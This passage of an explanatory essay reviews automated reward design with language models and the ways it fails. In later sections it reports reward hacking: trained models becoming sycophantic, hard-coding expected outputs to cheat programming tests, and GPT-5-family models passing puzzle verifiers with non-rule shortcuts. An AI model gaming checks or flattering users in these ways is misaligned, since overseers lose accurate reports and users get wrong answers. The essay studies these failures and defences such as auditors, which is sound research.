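The Reward Design Agent instead has GPT-5 judge videos of trained agents. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks, scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1 with an explanation, and then revises the reward code. If it watched five videos of each of 40 agents on a task with seven subtasks, it would give 1,400 scores (5 × 40 × 7), far fewer than if it scored every step.

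In one task, a humanoid had to push a package with both hands, but it leaned on it with its torso instead. The package still reached the goal, so measuring delivery alone would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and changed the code to scale the reward for forward movement by the weaker of the two hands' contacts. Over five rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

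Lee and colleagues report that their method averaged 0.70 for following instructions across four humanoid tasks, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the scores for following instructions were closer, at 0.95 and 0.87. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

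This system still has the older requirements. Its prompts include the environment's code, the test for success and the agent's success rate. Lee and colleagues also wrote their own instructions for the humanoid tasks, because the benchmark had none. The videos improved the results but didn't reduce the number of training runs, because both systems had the same computing budget.

### Can the search get cheaper?

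One way to save computing is to reject bad reward functions before training on them. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) describes CARD, which trains an agent on its first reward function and on later ones only if they pass a check. If a function fails, the language model receives the result of the check and writes a new version. With five rounds after the first, CARD therefore needs between one and six training runs, depending on how many functions pass.

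One such check would compare the rewards for a recorded theft and a recorded purchase. But it requires a recording of a theft, and someone or something has to mark the purchase as the better trip.

MLREF is designed to get more from each training run. Eureka rewrites the whole reward function in every round, so a useful part can disappear. MLREF instead keeps a pool of named parts, called modules, which the language model can add, delete or revise. Each module's weight depends on the model's judgement and on how closely the module's reward followed the agent's performance during training. If all the new versions do clearly worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

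MLREF used about as many training runs as Eureka. Its three searches, each with nine rounds of three candidates, make 81 runs, and Liu and colleagues gave Eureka 80. MLREF's average score was 25.2% above the best competing method on seven tasks that Liu and colleagues class as locomotion, and 6.6% above it on ten tasks with two robot hands. But Eureka had the highest score on eight of the 17 tasks and MLREF on only six, so a few large wins account for much of MLREF's lead. The pool starts empty for each task, so nothing carries over from one task to the next.

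Liu and colleagues saved computing for all the methods by training each candidate reward function for 3,000 epochs and only the final one for 20,000. An epoch is one cycle of collecting experience and updating the policy. Testing a candidate therefore took 85% fewer epochs than a full training run. The risk is that a reward can help early in training and do harm later, as the bonus for following the ball did in Breakout.

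Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, reports direct savings. The system, CoUR, has a language model write several versions of each part of the reward and gives the part an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = 1 − the higher of two similarity scores,

where one score compares the text of the code and the other its meaning. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1. The model rewrites parts with high uncertainty. CoUR then tunes the numbers in each part separately with Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses earlier results to choose which values to try next.

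The uncertainty check reduced the number of training iterations by 20%. Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster than letting the language model choose the numbers, and used 25% less computing for comparable results. Each of these figures compares CoUR with a version that lacks the feature. CoUR also had a higher success rate than Eureka on the two-handed tasks (65.6% against 55.3%), but Mo doesn't report the total number of training runs or hours for either system, so it's unclear whether a full CoUR search uses less computing than a Eureka search.

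The uncertainty score can also miss shared mistakes. If every version of a reward for getting the medicine leaves out payment, the versions agree and the score is low. Tuning the parts separately has a similar limit, because a setting that makes a robot faster may also make it fall.

### Which costs disappeared, and which moved?

Eureka needs no story collection, sentence clusters or plot graph, and its search also sets the reward amounts. This saves human work, although the search replaces some of that work with computing.

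The people who build the simulator now decide which facts the reward can use, and the people who evaluate the agent define success. This work is easy to overlook in benchmark experiments because it is finished before they begin. All 29 of Eureka's tasks came with working code and a measure of success, so the count of 400 candidate rewards leaves out the work other researchers had already done.

For a new errand, someone would have to program the shop, the queue, the pharmacist and a record of who has paid, then write the test for a successful trip. Quixote needed a simulated pharmacy too. With Eureka, a person who knows only about pharmacies can write the task description or comment on a video, but the fitness function has to be written by someone who also knows what the simulator records.

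## Which kinds of brittleness were cured, which remained and which grew worse?

A language model can usually distinguish buying medicine from picking it up, so it should avoid the false match that led Quixote's agent to steal. But rewards that a language model writes or judges can still leave something out, be given for the wrong thing, or be too large or too small, and the test of the finished agent can still repeat the same mistakes.

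### Missing events

Language models learn from so much text about everyday life that they can often fill in steps nobody mentions. A model used as a scorer can give theft a low score even if the prompt doesn't mention paying. Researchers have mostly measured this benefit indirectly, because benchmarks tend to record whether the agent finished the task, not how.

Rewards generated by language models can still leave out requirements. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods of automatic reward design, including the Reward Design Agent, on simulated robots. In one task, a robot has to scratch a patient's itch. A policy trained on a generated reward scored well on the benchmark's own reward function, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's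 separate measure based on human preferences. People who describe a task usually say what they want done and leave out much of how to do it, just as storytellers leave out waiting in line.

One possible reply is to make the agent cautious in situations the reward doesn't cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If the agent later meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, it considers the objectives the designer might have had and picks a plan that avoids risk. A robot whose designer had only imagined medicine behind a counter might leave boxes on an open shelf alone. The paper's experiments suggest that this method reduces harmful side effects. It can't help if the designer had open shelves in mind from the start but forgot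 about paying.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead looks for flaws in the reward before anyone uses the agent. The software picks environments in which the current reward might fail, and the designer revises the reward after seeing them. In one of these environments, a simulated self-driving car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, although a simple measure of difficulty rated such scenes as easy. Picking environments this way led to better rewards than picking them at random or picking the ones that looked hardest. But the designers in the experiment were also simulated and worked from a correct reward that the researchers had supplied, whereas a human designer would first have to notice what was wrong.

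### False matches in reward code

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* is the most detailed study of how generated reward code goes wrong. Most of its tests use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for nine of these worlds and for four simulated-robot tasks. The recurring failures were reward flooding, where small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing, and code based on a mistaken understanding of the environment. A third kind of failure, bonuses too small to guide the agent, was rarer and harder to identify. The study doesn't count how often each kind occurred.

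The misunderstandings are the errors most similar to Quixote's false matches. MiniGrid numbers its actions, and action 0 turns the agent left on the spot. A function that treats the numbers as compass directions might reward the agent for spinning when it should be crossing the room. Haiku's code also referred to information that the environment didn't provide.

A better description of the environment largely removed the errors that software can detect. When the prompt explained all seven actions and listed every available variable, an automatic check found no invalid action numbers or undocumented variables in any of the functions evaluated. A function could pass this check and still reward the wrong thing, because the check doesn't detect valid variables used with the wrong meaning. This still improves on Quixote, because one good description serves every task in the same environment.

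### When a scorer approves of superficial text

Scorers can give bad answers high scores for features that often accompany good ones, such as length or agreement with the user. To measure this, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained language models using reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. They counted three kinds of bad behaviour: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing needlessly long summaries, and cheating on programming tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

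The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. "Ensemble" means that each answer's score is the average of the scores from several separately trained reward models.

| Measure | Before reward training | One reward model | Ensemble | With an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Length of summary, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 157 |
| Cheating on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 18.4% |

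Training on the unrepaired reward nearly doubled sycophancy and made cheating 15 times as common. The ensemble helped, but if its members were trained on similar data, they may all overrate long answers, in which case averaging their scores doesn't correct the error.

The auditor works differently. Beigi and colleagues first train a "hacker", a language model that looks for answers with undeservedly high scores. The auditor learns from the reward model's internal activity to tell these answers from good ones, while the hacker learns to evade it. In the final training, the software uses

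reward = reward model's score × Aᵏ,

where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine and k sets how severe the correction is. With k = 1, a flattering answer with a score of 9 and an A of 0.1 earns 0.9, while an honest answer with a score of 6 and an A of 0.9 earns 5.4. Taken literally, the formula also shrinks negative scores, so a suspicious answer that scored −5 would lose only 0.5.

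The auditor removed most of the damage without making the model less useful. On held-out programming tests, the audited model solved 38.4% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 37.1% for the model trained on the plain reward. But the audited model still cheated almost five times as often as before reward training, a figure that relies on GPT-4's classification of cheating. These results may not apply to a language model that judges behaviour from a written prompt, which may have other weaknesses.

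A scorer's accuracy on ordinary examples can also be misleading. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows mathematically that a learned reward can have a low average error on its test data and still produce a very poor policy, because training changes the behaviour that the scorer has to judge. A sufficiently low error does guarantee a good policy. Suppose a scorer judges 99 out of 100 pharmacy trips correctly but gives a high score to a theft if the robot says "thank you" on the way out. Once the robot learns to do this on every trip, the scorer is wrong every time.

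### Wrong amounts

One of Haiku's reward functions for DoorKey, the task with the key and the locked door, added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collecting a high reward, and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a small bonus can make circling more rewarding than reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the shortest route takes 30 actions, an episode lasts up to 500 actions and γ is 0.99. The goal reward arrives with the thirtieth action, so its discounted value is 0.99²⁹, or 0.75. Even if all 30 actions were steps forward, their bonuses would add only 0.52, for a total of 1.27. An agent that keeps taking four steps forward and then turning earns 1.60 by the end of the episode without reaching the goal. Under these assumptions, circling earns more whenever the bonus exceeds about 0.014.

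The bonus is also harmful because the agent receives it on its first step forward, long before it has found the key. The agent therefore learns to walk forward before it has any evidence that the goal exists.

Rewarding each milestone only once prevents this. Another of Haiku's functions gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, and recorded each bonus so that the agent couldn't earn it again by circling. But the same function also gave a small reward for every step on which the agent held the key, so the agent could still accumulate reward just by holding it.

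### Can software detect and repair bad amounts?

The researchers had Haiku revise its rewards after short training runs of 500 episodes. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, the software warned of reward hacking. The circling agent in the example would trigger this warning, since it earns 8 before discounting for 400 steps forward but never succeeds. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, the software warned that the bonuses might be too weak. Haiku then received its old code, the results, the warnings and a list of common mistakes, and could revise the function up to three times.

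The table shows average success rates in five of the nine grid worlds.

| Task | No added reward | Haiku's first attempt | After revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, large version | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

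Haiku's first attempt at a reward function did worse than no added reward in three of the nine worlds: LavaGap, FourRooms and a smaller version of DoorKey. For the large DoorKey, the researchers trained agents on five different Haiku functions, five times each. Some functions worked almost every time and others almost never, and the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with a plausible range of 66% to 100%. A user who generates only one function may therefore get one that almost never works.

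Revision helped most on DoorKey and KeyCorridor. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because first attempts with the same total number of episodes reached only 57.9% and 54.8%.

The reward-hacking warnings were unreliable. In three test runs on KeyCorridor, switching them off raised success from 71% to 100%, which suggests that false alarms had led Haiku to damage good reward functions. In two tasks where a simulated robot has to run or hop forward, the software had no record of success to compare with the reward. It treated success as zero and issued the warning in every round, so Haiku kept removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, revising the reward this way scored 525, while ordinary training with the same number of episodes scored 882. Detecting a bad reward therefore depends on a trusted measure of success, as Eureka's search does.

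### How much depends on the wording of the prompt?

To find out which part of the feedback mattered, the researchers removed pieces of it:

| Feedback given to Haiku | DoorKey, large version | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about the current function | 97.6% | 86.7% |

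A few lines of general advice raised success on KeyCorridor by 59 percentage points. The further gain from the specific warnings could be due to chance, as could the gain on DoorKey from the general advice.

This raises the question of whether Haiku could have written a good function straight away if it had received the advice at the start. The researchers tested this with three language models and a prompt that contained the full description of the environment and the same warnings about common mistakes:

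| Language model | DoorKey, first attempt | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences between first attempts and revisions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only ten runs each, the experiment could have missed moderate benefits. Still, much of the original improvement evidently came from better instructions, which someone had to write after studying how earlier functions had failed.

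More information doesn't always help, either. When the researchers removed written messages such as "opened door" from the environment, success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. They suspect the messages had led Haiku to write overly specific rules. Each figure comes from only five runs with newly generated functions, so luck may account for some of the difference.

These experiments cover reward code. The clearest case for scorers is Motif, where rewording the prompt changed whether the agent looked for the real oracle or a hallucinated one.

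### Does automated search repeat the experts' mistakes?

Experts who tune rewards by hand often end up with a reward function that works only with the training settings they used. Booth, Knox and colleagues call this overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They used a small grid world with food and water in different corners, where an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty.

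The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. One function's average total score rose from at most about 20,000 to at least 86,000 after the change. Changing the learning algorithm also reshuffled the rankings. Across six pairs of algorithms and 107 functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

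Thirty people experienced in reinforcement learning then designed rewards for the same world. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that one of their earlier functions did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one standard algorithm. Of all participants, 53% submitted a function whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout; in one case, that policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

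Most participants had judged each situation on its own, giving better situations larger rewards, and overlooked how the rewards would add up over an episode. Reward flooding looks like the same mistake, since a small bonus for one step forward is reasonable but the bonuses for hundreds of steps add up to too much. Language models may have picked up this mistake from code that people wrote, but this is a guess.

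Automated search can overfit in the same way, and much faster. Booth and colleagues' participants tried about four different reward functions each, while Eureka may try 400. Ma and colleagues' final retraining couldn't reveal this kind of overfitting, because it used the same training settings. Retraining with the best few candidates and a different algorithm would show whether they had overfitted to the original one. The risk for Eureka is still an inference, because Booth and colleagues studied only people working in one simple world.

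### Tests that miss the same things as the reward

Eureka's fitness function and the automatic checks used for mathematics and programming are defined separately from the reward's wording, so they avoid the simplest form of Quixote's problem. But if the agent trains on the check itself, both the reward and the test omit anything the check doesn't measure.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, demonstrate this with puzzles about trains. A language model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled as going east or west, and has to find the rule. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The automatic check only tests whether the answer gives the right direction for each train. "Train 0 goes east" therefore passes, although it isn't a rule and gives no information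 about any other train.

The solution is to rename the trains and cars and run the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but an answer that depends on the name "train 0" fails. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, all trained with rewards from automatic checks, produced shortcuts that passed the original check and failed the new one. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, produced none. Some shortcuts were hard to spot because they looked like general rules but referred to individual cars by name.

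These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the training was responsible. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renaming test. Midway through training, a gap opened between the rewards the first copy earned and those it would have earned under the renaming test, and it kept growing. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that a better check can remove a particular shortcut, though so far only for train puzzles. Designing such a check also requires knowing which changes should leave a correct answer correct. Renaming trains is an obvious choice, but an equivalent test for politeness would be much harder to design.

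Even a respected benchmark can reward the wrong behaviour. In the comparison of six reward-design methods, some simulated humanoids scored highly on walking or crawling tasks while flailing wildly. The researchers wrote two simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and both scored about as well. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Only two people rated the videos, and both had worked on the study, but most viewers could tell rocking in place from walking.

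Judging robots from videos solved only part of the problem. The raters' judgements of whether the robot had finished its task correlated well with the benchmark on simple arm movements (0.78), but poorly on the assistive tasks (0.36) and the humanoid ones (0.26). Videos don't show how hard a robot is pressing. A model that judged the videos also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant part, and the researchers discovered this only by looking at the clips themselves.

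Another option is to test the reward function directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares a person's preferences among sets of behaviour with the reward function's ranking of them. According to the paper, the result is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. The test also can't reveal a fault in behaviour that nobody thought to include.

### Do stronger models find more gaps?

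The train puzzles provide the most direct evidence that they do. When Helff and colleagues let GPT-5 mini use more computing to reason before answering, its shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 and then to 84. Across all the models, the easier half of the difficulty levels produced 40 shortcuts and the harder half 458. On difficult puzzles, a shortcut may have been easier to find than the rule.

Bad behavior learned on one task can also spread to others. Beigi and colleagues found that a language model trained to exploit a scorer on programming tasks became 22.5% more sycophantic, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy. Quixote's mistakes, such as John repeatedly showing his gun, stayed within one environment because each new environment had its own stories and matches.

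Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the problem is general. A judge reduces many human concerns to a single score, so very different answers can earn the same reward. Harder training then pushes the agent towards whichever high-scoring answer is easiest to produce, and an agent that trains on a language model's verdicts can learn that model's blind spots. If one model judges thousands of tasks, the same blind spot could affect all of them. The argument is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure how often this happens. The comparison of reward-design methods predicts that stronger language models will widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour, but this too is only a hypothesis.

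Stronger models may also write better rewards. With the complete prompt, Opus 5's first attempts on KeyCorridor led to 84.2% success and Haiku's to 52.1%. The danger seems to come more from strengthening the agent that trains on a reward than the model that writes it. A programmer who spots a line such as "+0.02 for every step forward" in reward code can also delete it.

Defences can also carry over between tasks. Beigi and colleagues found that an auditor trained on one kind of exploitation also helped suppress the others. But to train it, they needed examples of good answers, which they checked against a separate measure of success for each task.
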